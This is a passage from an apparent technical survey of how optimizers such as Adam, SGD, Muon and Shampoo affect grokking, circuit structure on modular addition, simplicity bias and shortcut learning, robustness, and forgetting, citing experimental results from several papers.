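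The difference in generalization is larger here than in most comparisons between optimizers. Training accuracy is perfect both before and after grokking, but in modular division, accuracy on unseen problems rises from about 1% to about 100%. At a fixed number of steps, epsilon or the precision of the loss can determine which of these two solutions a run ends with.

### Precision as a hidden training setting

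Papers on optimizers report the learning rate and weight decay, but they less often discuss the number format of the loss. Barron and colleagues varied it on addition modulo 31, with weight decay of 1 and the default epsilon:

| Number format of the loss | Lead at which the correct gradient rounds to zero | Test accuracy, standard loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
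| 32-bit | 16.6 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Effects this strong are probably rare in large training runs. Barron and colleagues write that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training, where weight decay and small batches also limit the scores. But losses do round to zero there. In a language model with 110 million weights, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, many of them in fixed phrases, such as the end of "example.org". Computing the loss in 64 bits did not slow the growth of the scores. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 498, compared with 183 in 32 bits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to frequent words, which pull the average row and the average features in the same direction, while the rounding error pulls them apart. A higher average score need not change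 any prediction, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax.

Numerical details can also change whether an individual run groks without making grokking more or less common overall. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%. Each seed ran once with one processor thread and once with four. The thread count changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so only the rounding. The outcome flipped for 49 of 300 seeds. Accuracy fell from 80% to 0% for one seed and rose from 25% to 100% for another. But the total hardly changed, with 74 runs grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped 19 of 100 seeds, with totals of 86 and 85.

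Weight decay, by contrast, had a large effect on the share of runs that grokked, which was 20% without it, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. The 27% matches the 300 runs on four threads, while the other shares come from only ten seeds each. The test set had only 20 problems, since the other 80 of the 100 possible sums were in the training set.

In this small network, rounding affects which seeds generalize, and weight decay affects how many do. With only one run per setting, it is easy to mistake one effect for the other. In Ootani's early runs, running on a GPU seemed to cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 45%, but the difference disappeared in the larger comparison with matched seeds. Ootani leaves open whether networks with many more weights are as sensitive, since rounding errors may average out in them.

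## Modular addition: the same algorithm in different circuits

The numerical precision of the loss and Adam's epsilon can determine whether a network ever learns modular arithmetic. Networks that do learn it give almost the same answers whichever optimizer trained them, so they differ mostly in how they compute those answers. Researchers know how small networks compute modular addition, which makes it a good task for studying these differences.

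### Adding with angles

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, and adding two angles gives the answer. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that small transformers solve modular addition in this way. For a modulus p, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle θa, where θ = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. It combines the points for a and b according to the identities

```
cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb
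sin θ(a + b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb
```

and gives each possible answer c the score cos θ(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With p = 31 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.98. Adding the frequency k = 6 raises the right answer's score to 2, while the best wrong answer reaches only 1.51. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that on the order of log p random frequencies are usually enough to give the right answer a clear lead. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the computation as a majority vote over frequencies. It attributes the clean final set to weight decay, which removes the other frequencies during grokking.

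A network can implement this algorithm with different numbers of neurons (hidden units). A ReLU neuron cannot multiply two numbers, so the network approximates the products with small or large groups of neurons that share a frequency and differ in their offsets along the circle. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) call the procedure the algorithm and its implementation in neurons the circuit, and ask whether the training method affects the circuit when the algorithm stays the same.

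### 154 neurons or 254

They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the 961 possible sums. Their baseline was full-batch Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.001 in the older form, which adds the decay to the gradient. The networks fitted the training sums after about 100 steps and passed 95% accuracy on the held-out sums more than 1,000 steps later.

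To measure the size of the circuit in the first hidden layer, Sager and colleagues took the length a of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights and computed

```
effective neurons = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²)
```

Four neurons with equal lengths count as 4. If the lengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, they count as 1.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons in the layer gives the participation, which is 100% when all lengths are equal.

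With Adam, the layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 of its 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weight vectors less than a tenth of the average length. Sager and colleagues then changed only the gradients entering Adam. They rescaled the part for each first-layer neuron's incoming weights to the same length, without changing its direction. With this credit equalization, the layer had about 254 effective neurons.

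Training loss, margin and overall weight size stayed within a few percent of the reference, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or from about one wrong answer in the 384 held-out sums to about nine. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, however, both methods reached 99.8%, with 332 effective neurons for Adam and 2,046 for the equalized version.

Outgoing weights alone can mislead because, as with sharpness, rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change them without changing any output. The difference was smaller but still present under two measures that avoid this problem. When Sager and colleagues weighted each neuron by its average activity, participation rose from 34% to 81%. When they instead removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in the correct answer's score, participation rose from 42% to 80%.

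The circuit shrinks during the delay before generalization. Participation fell from above 99% when the networks first fitted the training data to between 59% and 67% by the time they generalized. This shrinkage is partly reversible. Switching a finished network from Adam to credit equalization raised participation above 95% within 300 steps, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching from credit equalization to Adam reduced participation to 72% after 30,000 steps, and it was still falling.

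### Why neurons drop out

Rescaling gradients has an effect even though Adam divides out their size, because the older form of weight decay passes through the same division. If a neuron's gradient is much smaller than its decay term, most of Adam's full-sized step shrinks the neuron's weights toward zero. Its gradients can then stay small because the error signal it receives passes through its own outgoing weights.

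Sager and colleagues tested this by rescaling the two terms separately for each neuron:

| Rescaled for each neuron | Participation | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (plain Adam) | 61% | 84 | 99.5% |
| gradient | 99% | 0 | 97.6% |
| weight decay, by the inverse factor | 99% | 0 | 97.9% |
| gradient and weight decay, by the same factor | 57% | 92 | 99.6% |

Changing the ratio of gradient to decay spreads the circuit even if the gradients stay unequal, while equalizing the gradients without changing that ratio does not. In general, a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the part of its update that does not come from the gradient.

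Epsilon can play the same role as weight decay. Sager and colleagues used AdamW to train a transformer with 4,096 neurons in its fully connected layer, and the gradients eventually fell far below epsilon. Adam then no longer scaled them up to full size, and the weight decay, which AdamW applies outside the division, outweighed the weakest gradients. Participation was 61%, and it rose to 98% when they divided epsilon by each neuron's rescaling factor. The condition explains this case less completely, because participation still rose to 82% when they equalized the gradients but kept their ratio to epsilon fixed.

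The form of weight decay matters more here than the choice of optimizer. With AdamW, the original kind of network had a participation of 91% even without credit equalization, which raised it only to 96%. Adam's division therefore does not always produce the concentrated circuit.

### Nine optimizers on the same sums

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. The delay in this table is the number of steps between fitting the training sums and passing 95% on the held-out ones:

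| Optimizer | What it rescales together | Delay | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | a whole layer | 500–650 | 61% |
| Lion | each weight (sign only) | 650–700 | 54% |
| RMSProp | each weight | 1,200–1,350 | 47% |
| Adafactor | each weight, by row and column averages | 1,200–1,350 | 52% |
| Adam | each weight | 1,300–1,550 | 60% |
| LAMB | each weight, then a whole layer | 2,150–2,400 | 54% |
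| Nero | each neuron | 4,450–7,000 | 99% |
| Muon | a weight matrix | 7,450–7,800 | 52% |
| Shampoo | a weight matrix | 12,200–13,100 | 56% |

Only Nero, which scales the gradient of each neuron separately, spread the computation over the whole layer. This fits a controlled experiment in which each group of neurons shared one rescaling factor. Participation stayed at about 60% with groups of eight or more, and rose to 70% with groups of four, 75% with pairs and 99% with single neurons.

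But Nero also ran without weight decay, while the other eight used the older form of weight decay, so the table does not separate the two causes. Normalizing each neuron is not enough by itself. Adam-mini, a variant of Adam with one denominator per neuron, stayed at 59% because it divides the gradient and the decay by the same number. A matched run of Adam without weight decay would not separate the causes either, since such runs did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

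Networks trained with each of the nine optimizers learned the angle algorithm. Sager and colleagues fitted the formula for the scores to each network's outputs, and it explained only 42% to 68% of their variation. Still, for both the reference and the equalized network, a formula fitted only to the training sums classified every held-out sum correctly. Networks trained by different methods resembled each other about as much as networks trained by the same method from different starting weights. However, the equalized networks relied on somewhat more frequencies. With just the six strongest, they reached 69% test accuracy, compared with 86% for the reference.

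Some training methods never found the algorithm. Sign descent, the simplified stand-in for Adam in several theorems, fitted the training sums, but its accuracy on the held-out sums stayed near zero for 15,000 steps. The same happened with feedback alignment, which sends the error signal backward through fixed random matrices. Sager and colleagues trace these failures to weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights in directions that do not affect the training outputs. In the failed runs, much more weight remained in these directions.

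### What a larger circuit costs and gains

The number of neurons matters once someone changes the network after training:

| Test on the addition network | Concentrated (Adam) | Spread out (equalized) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Steps to learn subtraction to 90% accuracy | 640 | 1,540 |
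| Steps to learn multiplication to 90% accuracy | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The spread-out circuit tolerates damage better because no small set of neurons carries most of the computation. The concentrated circuit is easier to compress because its unused neurons can be removed without affecting addition. Those neurons also help the network learn subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition. When Sager and colleagues deleted them first, learning subtraction took 1,204 steps instead of 652, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two circuits. A new network needed 1,410 steps, so the spread-out network gained nothing from having learned addition. Multiplication does not use those frequencies, and a new network learned it in 1,200 steps, faster than either network that had learned addition.

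Researchers who study how networks work internally often prune a network to find the smallest part that still does the task. At a width of 2,048, pruning to 95% accuracy left an average of 73 neurons after Adam and 171 after credit equalization. It left 18 in a network where each neuron had an extra adjustable scaling factor, also subject to weight decay. A pruned circuit thus depends partly on how the network was trained. Participation does not reliably predict the circuit's size. At a width of 256, networks trained with AdamW had far higher participation than those trained with Adam, but pruning left almost the same number of neurons, 77 for AdamW and 70 for Adam.

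### Clock, Pizza and the level of description

Changing the architecture may alter the algorithm itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm that uses the circle. The method from the beginning of this section, which they call the Clock, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points.

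On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both give 4. Their midpoints lie in the directions of 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For this it needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, and no multiplication. The weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. The Pizza score is therefore the Clock score times a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

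```
|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos θ(a + b − c)
```

Networks compensate by combining several circles. A Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three.

They then varied how much of the attention mechanism, which can multiply, the network could use. With little attention, networks learned the Pizza algorithm, and with a lot they learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles, so many networks fitted neither description. In this study, what a network learned depended on its width, depth, attention and starting weights. The study did not compare optimizers. All the networks that Sager and colleagues checked fell on the Clock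 side of Zhong and colleagues' test.

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' networks of each type. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found the same flat disc of midpoints in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each group. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. In the other paper, McCracken and colleagues go further, describing all these networks as versions of one procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the correct sum.

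The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. The less detail about the neurons counts, the fewer ways the optimizer has to change which algorithm a network learns. McCracken and colleagues explicitly allow Clock and Pizza circuits as different implementations of their procedure. The discs are also compatible with the 2023 measurements of the networks' outputs, in which the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in one typical Pizza network and much less in a typical Clock network.

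### Faster grokking or a different solution

The grokking delays in the table of nine optimizers differ by a factor of more than 20, but eight of the optimizers end with circuits of similar size, so speed and solution can vary separately. The ranking by speed also depends on the setup. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, which used Adam's learning rate for almost every optimizer, Muon took five times as long as Adam, whereas Tveit and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Muon groks faster than AdamW.

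Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon produces this speed. Besides equalizing the singular values of each update, common versions of Muon multiply the result by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Wang trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with each part switched on or off, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with five seeds:

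| Method | Steps until accuracy first reaches 95% | Steps until it stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Equal singular values only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Shape factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon with one polynomial round instead of five | 1,544 | 3,136 |

Equalizing the singular values helps, while the shape factor has no measurable effect. With a single round of the polynomial, the network reaches the threshold soonest but often loses the solution again, so the ranking depends on whether one compares speed or stability. The advantage of full Muon over AdamW also depends on the task. On subtraction, Muon was slower, taking 8,925 steps to AdamW's 5,850.

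Wang also reports a different solution with Muon. When the networks first generalized, the largest singular value of their weights was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. The vectors that represent the numbers concentrated on a few frequencies with AdamW, but contained all frequencies about equally with Muon. Untrained vectors would look equally even, so Wang measured how much the vectors had changed during training, and found a change of about 99% of their original size with both optimizers. But shrinking the vectors almost to zero would give the same figure, so this check does not show that Muon learned a new representation. The even spread may not extend to the whole network. In a Muon-trained transformer in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), five frequencies dominated the final internal representation. The same five still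 dominated after test accuracy had fallen from 100% to 19%, so a network can have the right frequencies and still add incorrectly.

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) found that one-layer transformers generalized sooner with higher learning rates and with stronger weight decay. Applying layer normalization to the input of the fully connected layer gave the fastest generalization, while applying it only to the inputs that determine the attention scores prevented generalization for at least 10,000 passes over the data. The four main variants, including one without normalization, all ended with the same kind of periodic code for the numbers.

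The same paper corrects a popular experiment in which researchers multiply a network's output by a constant α. A large α is supposed to produce "lazy" training, where the network fits the data while its internal features barely change. With SGD and squared error, the gradient grows like α², so earlier work divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps equal. But AdamW already divides out the gradient's size, so at α = 2 this rule makes its steps four times smaller and, in common software, also weakens the weight decay fourfold. A larger α delayed grokking under this rule, but sped it up when Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. The apparent effect of output scale came mostly from the optimizer's step size.

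The solution can change without a large change in the training loss. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used Muon-like updates whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. In all 20 runs, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

### Beyond modular addition

Sager and colleagues found the same contrast on several other small tasks. Credit equalization raised participation from 70% to 97% when networks learned to combine permutations of five objects, and from 15% to 96% when they learned to tell whether three relevant bits contained an odd number of ones. It made no difference on handwritten digits or in a standard small transformer for addition, where participation was already above 95%.

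They also tested the condition in a language model with 30 million weights, trained to write children's stories. With Adam and the older weight decay, 24% of the neurons in its fully connected layers were nearly unused. Balancing each neuron's decay against its gradient cut this to 1.3% and lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.378 to 1.367. AdamW left 0.9% nearly unused and reached a loss of 1.330. So the mechanism carries over to text, but balancing the decay matters little for developers who already use AdamW. The problem may matter more with Muon, since Sager and colleagues cite a 2026 report that it leaves some neurons in large language models permanently inactive because their updates stay small.

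The claim that the algorithm stays the same is harder to extend beyond modular addition. There, a known formula predicts what each network should compute, and researchers can check every possible input. Nobody has such a formula for writing stories, so the language-model experiment shows how many neurons remain in use, but not whether the two models work in the same way. Transfer was also faster only between operations that share frequencies, and natural tasks rarely overlap so neatly.

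## Learning features one at a time or all at once: SGD, Adam and Muon

Networks that learned modular addition with different optimizers gave almost the same answers. But when several patterns, or features, in the training data predict the answer, the optimizer can affect which one a network relies on, so two networks that fit the data equally well can disagree about new inputs. GD and SGD tend to learn the strongest or simplest feature first and others later, which is known as simplicity bias. Muon learns features at more similar speeds, and in several experiments Adam does too.

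Developers now use Muon to train some of the largest language models. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as examples, citing the models' technical reports.

### Two laws for learning time

A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity computes VUx from an input x. The training data determine a target matrix that the product VU should match. Each singular value s of the target is the strength of one component, and a stronger component accounts for more of the relation between inputs and answers.

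Under GD, a component grows at a rate proportional to its own size and its strength, as in the matrix-recovery problem. Simplified Muon leaves out momentum and makes all nonzero singular values of each update exactly 1, so every component of U and V grows at the same constant speed. After time t, each factor has size t and their product has size t². Growth stops when the product reaches s:

```
GD:               time to half of the target ≈ log(s/σ₀) / (2s)
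simplified Muon:  size at time t = min(t², s),  so time = √s
```

Here σ₀ is the component's tiny starting size. Under GD, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong components finish first. Under simplified Muon, it is proportional to √s, so weak ones do. For two components of strength 4 and 1, with σ₀ = 10⁻⁶, the times to reach 99% of the target are:

| Method | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
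|---|---|---|
| GD | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Simplified Muon | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The two methods move the weights different distances in one unit of time, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

With GD, by the time the network has fully learned the strong component, the weak one has reached a size of only about 0.0001. The network is then close to rank 1, and the loss stays almost flat until the weak component has grown. With simplified Muon, both components have size 1 when the weak one is fully learned, so the network has learned a quarter of the strong one by then.

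The GD law comes from Saxe and colleagues (2014), and the Muon law from Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026). *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the two and examines the consequences. Both laws assume tiny starting weights, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, infinitely small steps and the full dataset at every step. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, follows the same square-root law as Muon when the matrices are diagonal, which is why it reached the weaker target first in the matrix-recovery example.

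Dragutinović and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention layer that has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. GD trains one attention head at a time, while simplified Muon trains all heads together. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With equal starting weights and a long input, the head for the weaker direction takes 16 times as long to train as the other under GD, but only 1.6 times as long under simplified Muon.

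In the two-layer linear network, both methods eventually reach the same matrix, so the order of learning can change the outcome only if training stops early or the data don't determine the correct output for some inputs.

### A faint shortcut and a bright one

Dragutinović and colleagues used handwritten digits to test what happens when one of two features is a shortcut. In every training image, they lit up one pixel whose position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by the handwriting or by the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network for ten passes over the data with SGD, Adam and full Muon, choosing a learning rate for each optimizer.

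Each test image carried the pixel for the preceding digit, to show which feature a network used. If a network was given a handwritten 5 with the pixel for 4, it relied on the handwriting if it answered 5 and on the pixel if it answered 4. By the end of training, the network trained with SGD relied more often on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more often on the pixel. The SGD network's reliance on the handwriting was still stable after 100 passes through the training data.

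On images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel had been faint, but a lower one when it had been bright. The two time laws suggest why. If the handwriting has strength 4 and the pixel strength 1, GD first learns a network that uses only the handwriting, while simplified Muon passes through one that uses both equally. If the strengths are reversed, GD first learns a network that uses only the pixel, so simplified Muon's equal mixture is better.

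The pattern persisted when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD in the main version of the experiment. A linear readout could extract both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features, but their answers relied on each feature to different degrees.

Peak accuracy is the best score at any point during training, but someone who did not know about the shortcut would have no pixel-free images to find that point with. The linear model also does not explain why the pixel ended up dominant under Muon, because in that model both methods finish with the same strengths.

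### One shared rule or many separate ones

When the training data don't determine every output, the order of learning can matter even after the training loss reaches zero. Dragutinović and colleagues built a toy model of a system that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Seven input sources each represent the numbers 1 to 4 with their own four vectors, and seven output channels should all return the same fixed vector for a given number. Each source has its own encoder and each channel its own decoder, but all signals pass through one shared 64-by-64 layer. The network has no nonlinearities.

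Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. Source 1 occurs with channels 1 and 2, source 2 with channels 2 and 3, and so on, up to source 7 with channels 7 and 1. A network can fit these 14 by memorizing each combination or by translating every source into one common code, and only the common code gives correct answers for the other 35.

The network trained with SGD gave correct outputs for combinations it had never seen, while the one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 training combinations equally well but did poorly on the rest. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, with one direction for each number, and a much higher effective rank after simplified Muon.

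The explanation again involves growth rates. Under GD, a part of the shared layer that serves many combinations grows faster than a part that serves only one, because it receives gradient from all of them. Simplified Muon makes both grow at the same speed, so the common code loses this advantage.

Their third experiment used full Muon and a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. The network had to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With a step of 3, for example, the sequence is 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6, 1. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The network trained with SGD continued sequences with a step of −2 nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. Adam and AdamW also seemed to fail. The result was the same with three or four heads per layer, and when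 the step left out of training was −1 instead.

However, SGD performed worse when the heads had rank 8 or 4 instead of 12, and its success disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added fully connected layers between the attention layers. Language models normally use all three, so this experiment is weak evidence about them.

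The reason Muon failed is also uncertain. SGD's solution relied more on one head, while Muon's used both about equally, which fits the theory that Muon learns related skills in separate heads. But Muon also failed when each layer had only one head. Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the steps one after another helped.

### Where Adam avoids the shortcut

Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that GD learned a straight boundary on clustered data and Adam a bent one, also found that Adam consistently did better on data with misleading features. In one task, a network had to tell images of the digit 0 from those of 1 and 2. In training, every 0 had a red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one. At test time, they swapped the colours.

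In another task, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the photograph matched it in all of them. A third task used strings of 50 yes-or-no values, where a single value agreed with the label most of the time and a rule involving eight other values always did.

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
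| Coloured patch, colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and photograph, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule on yes-or-no values | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The worst group is the set of test images, grouped by label and digit, on which the network was least accurate. Even with Adam, the network got only 14% of that group right, so it still relied mostly on the digit. Refitting the last layer on balanced data shows how much the earlier layers had learned about the photographs. The network trained with SGD reached 71% after refitting, although its original last layer had made almost no use of what the earlier layers had learned about the photographs.

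Adam also did better than SGD for the worst group on four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text. Its advantage was small on data without a misleading feature. In the cluster experiment, Adam's accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher at a similar training loss. Vasudeva and colleagues say that simplicity bias can also help on new data of the same kind as the training data, and they do not recommend Adam in general.

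*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out a limitation of the third task. The task's reliable rule is a staircase: the label is plus if x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is not negative, where each x is +1 or −1. In a version with two values, x₁ = +1 always means plus, while x₁ = −1 means plus only half the time, so a network can make progress by learning x₁ alone. Under a parity rule, where the label is x₁x₂, neither value alone helps predict the label. Adam's advantage on a rule that a network can learn in steps may not carry over to a rule where no single value helps.

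### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared the optimizers on larger networks. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and the language models GPT-2 (124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (354 million) on web text. Each optimizer had the same training budget and a learning rate tuned for it. Most results are averages over three random seeds, but GPT-2 Medium was run only once.

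They tested the image networks on pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions, and the language models on text with typos. To measure transfer, they froze the image networks and trained only a new linear classifier on the networks' features. For the language models, they measured transfer by fine-tuning on instruction datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

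| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, recognizing car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, recognizing car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, text with typing errors (perplexity) | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, text with typing errors (perplexity) | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |
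| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions (perplexity) | 16.3 | not tested | 15.1 |

Muon had the best average in every row, but often by a small margin. On the ResNet-18, its lead over SGD on corrupted images was about as large as the variation between seeds, and SGD was slightly better on blur and digital distortions. Muon's advantage over Adam on corrupted text was about 5%. These are absolute scores, so we can't tell whether Muon makes models especially resistant to corruption or just better on all inputs.

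The networks also differed in the effective rank of their features. Averaged over the layers of the vision transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. In GPT-2, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap was much smaller, 29.7 with Muon and 28.3 with Adam.

Ruan and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why this can be useful when classes come in groups, such as breeds of dog. Each input has one feature shared by its group and one of its own. Telling groups apart is easier because all members of a group contribute to the shared feature. If each group has eight members and the two features are equally large, Adam's sign-based form separates groups nine times as strongly as it separates members of the same group. For simplified Muon, the ratio is three. Muon's solution therefore has a higher effective rank and, at the same training loss,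 a larger average margin. GD's ratio is higher than Muon's until the loss becomes extremely small.

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, also found higher effective rank alongside better accuracy, this time in networks that respect geometric symmetries by construction. On a standard set of 3D objects, Muon was more accurate than Adam with every architecture they tried. Its solutions had higher effective rank in both weights and features. They also had larger curvature, so in this case the sharper solutions were more accurate.

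### How much a network forgets

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer can also affect how well a network keeps what it learned earlier. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in sequence. Each task used the same handwritten digits, but with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, then compared them over ten trials, starting all three from the same weights in each trial. After the third task, the network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over the three tasks, and its hidden layer had the lowest effective rank.

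In a related experiment, a network trained on only the digits 0 and 1 for one pass over the data, then only 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a smaller learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept only some accuracy on earlier pairs, but its features for different digits overlapped less than with Adam.

Their explanation is that SGD treats every weight separately, overshoots, and corrects itself, which disturbs features that earlier tasks need. Shampoo's matrices account for how changes in different weights interact, so a new task should interfere less with old ones. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because training on each shuffled task stopped when the test error stopped improving. The optimizers may therefore have trained for different numbers of steps, and a shorter run has fewer chances to overwrite old knowledge. The networks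 were also very small, with 100 hidden units in the run whose effective rank they examined.

Shampoo is closely related to Muon. If it built its matrices from the current gradient alone, its original form would make all singular values of the update equal, as Muon does. But Shampoo lowered the effective rank here, while Muon raised it on ImageNet and web text, so equalizing the singular values of updates does not always produce high-rank features.

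### Why the results point in different directions

Learning the strongest feature first helps only when that feature is the right one. SGD did better when the handwriting was a stronger feature than the pixel. In the tasks of Vasudeva and colleagues, the misleading feature was always the simpler one, so an optimizer that quickly learned the other feature had an advantage. Neither dataset shows how often the strongest feature in ordinary data is misleading.

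The experiments also differ in what they count as generalization. In the toy system with seven sources, one rule explains everything, and extra directions in the shared layer only store separate answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and features that distinguish more of them are useful for recognizing new objects. In other tasks, storing separate answers can be the goal. Dragutinović and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of memorization. In one, by Wang and colleagues, Muon did better than Adam at learning biographical facts that occurred with very different frequencies. In the other, by Liu, Wang and Zhang, a GPT-2 model trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than its SGD and Adam counterparts. Both results are consistent with Muon learning rare patterns quickly, which may help or hurt depending on the task.

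Small batches can restore the order of learning. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that simplified Muon learns features in parallel when each step uses the full dataset, but learns strong features first when the batches are small. As a simpler example, suppose each step is the sign of a single gradient, which is 0.4 for a strong feature and 0.1 for a weak one, and small batches add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign is then correct 66% of the time for the strong feature and 54% for the weak one, so the average steps are 0.31 and 0.08, whereas both would be 1 without noise. Noise therefore makes the average step depend on the size of the gradient again, as it does under GD. The toy experiments that favoured SGD also used batches, so their noise was apparently too weak to restore the order.

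The learning rate can also reverse a comparison between optimizers. In the matrix-recovery experiments, Muon did very well at some learning rates and badly at others, so it doesn't always miss simple structure. Barsbey and colleagues showed that with SGD, a larger learning rate can itself reduce a network's reliance on spurious features.

The schedule is especially important for Muon, because its steps do not shrink as the error does. When Shen and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare's works with a constant learning rate, Muon lowered the loss quickly for the first 500 steps and then levelled off at a relatively high value. Decaying the rate helped later in training but slowed early progress. Their experiments suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW partway through can keep the fast start and still improve the final loss. Comparing optimizers after 500 steps could therefore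 favour a different one than comparing them at the end of training.

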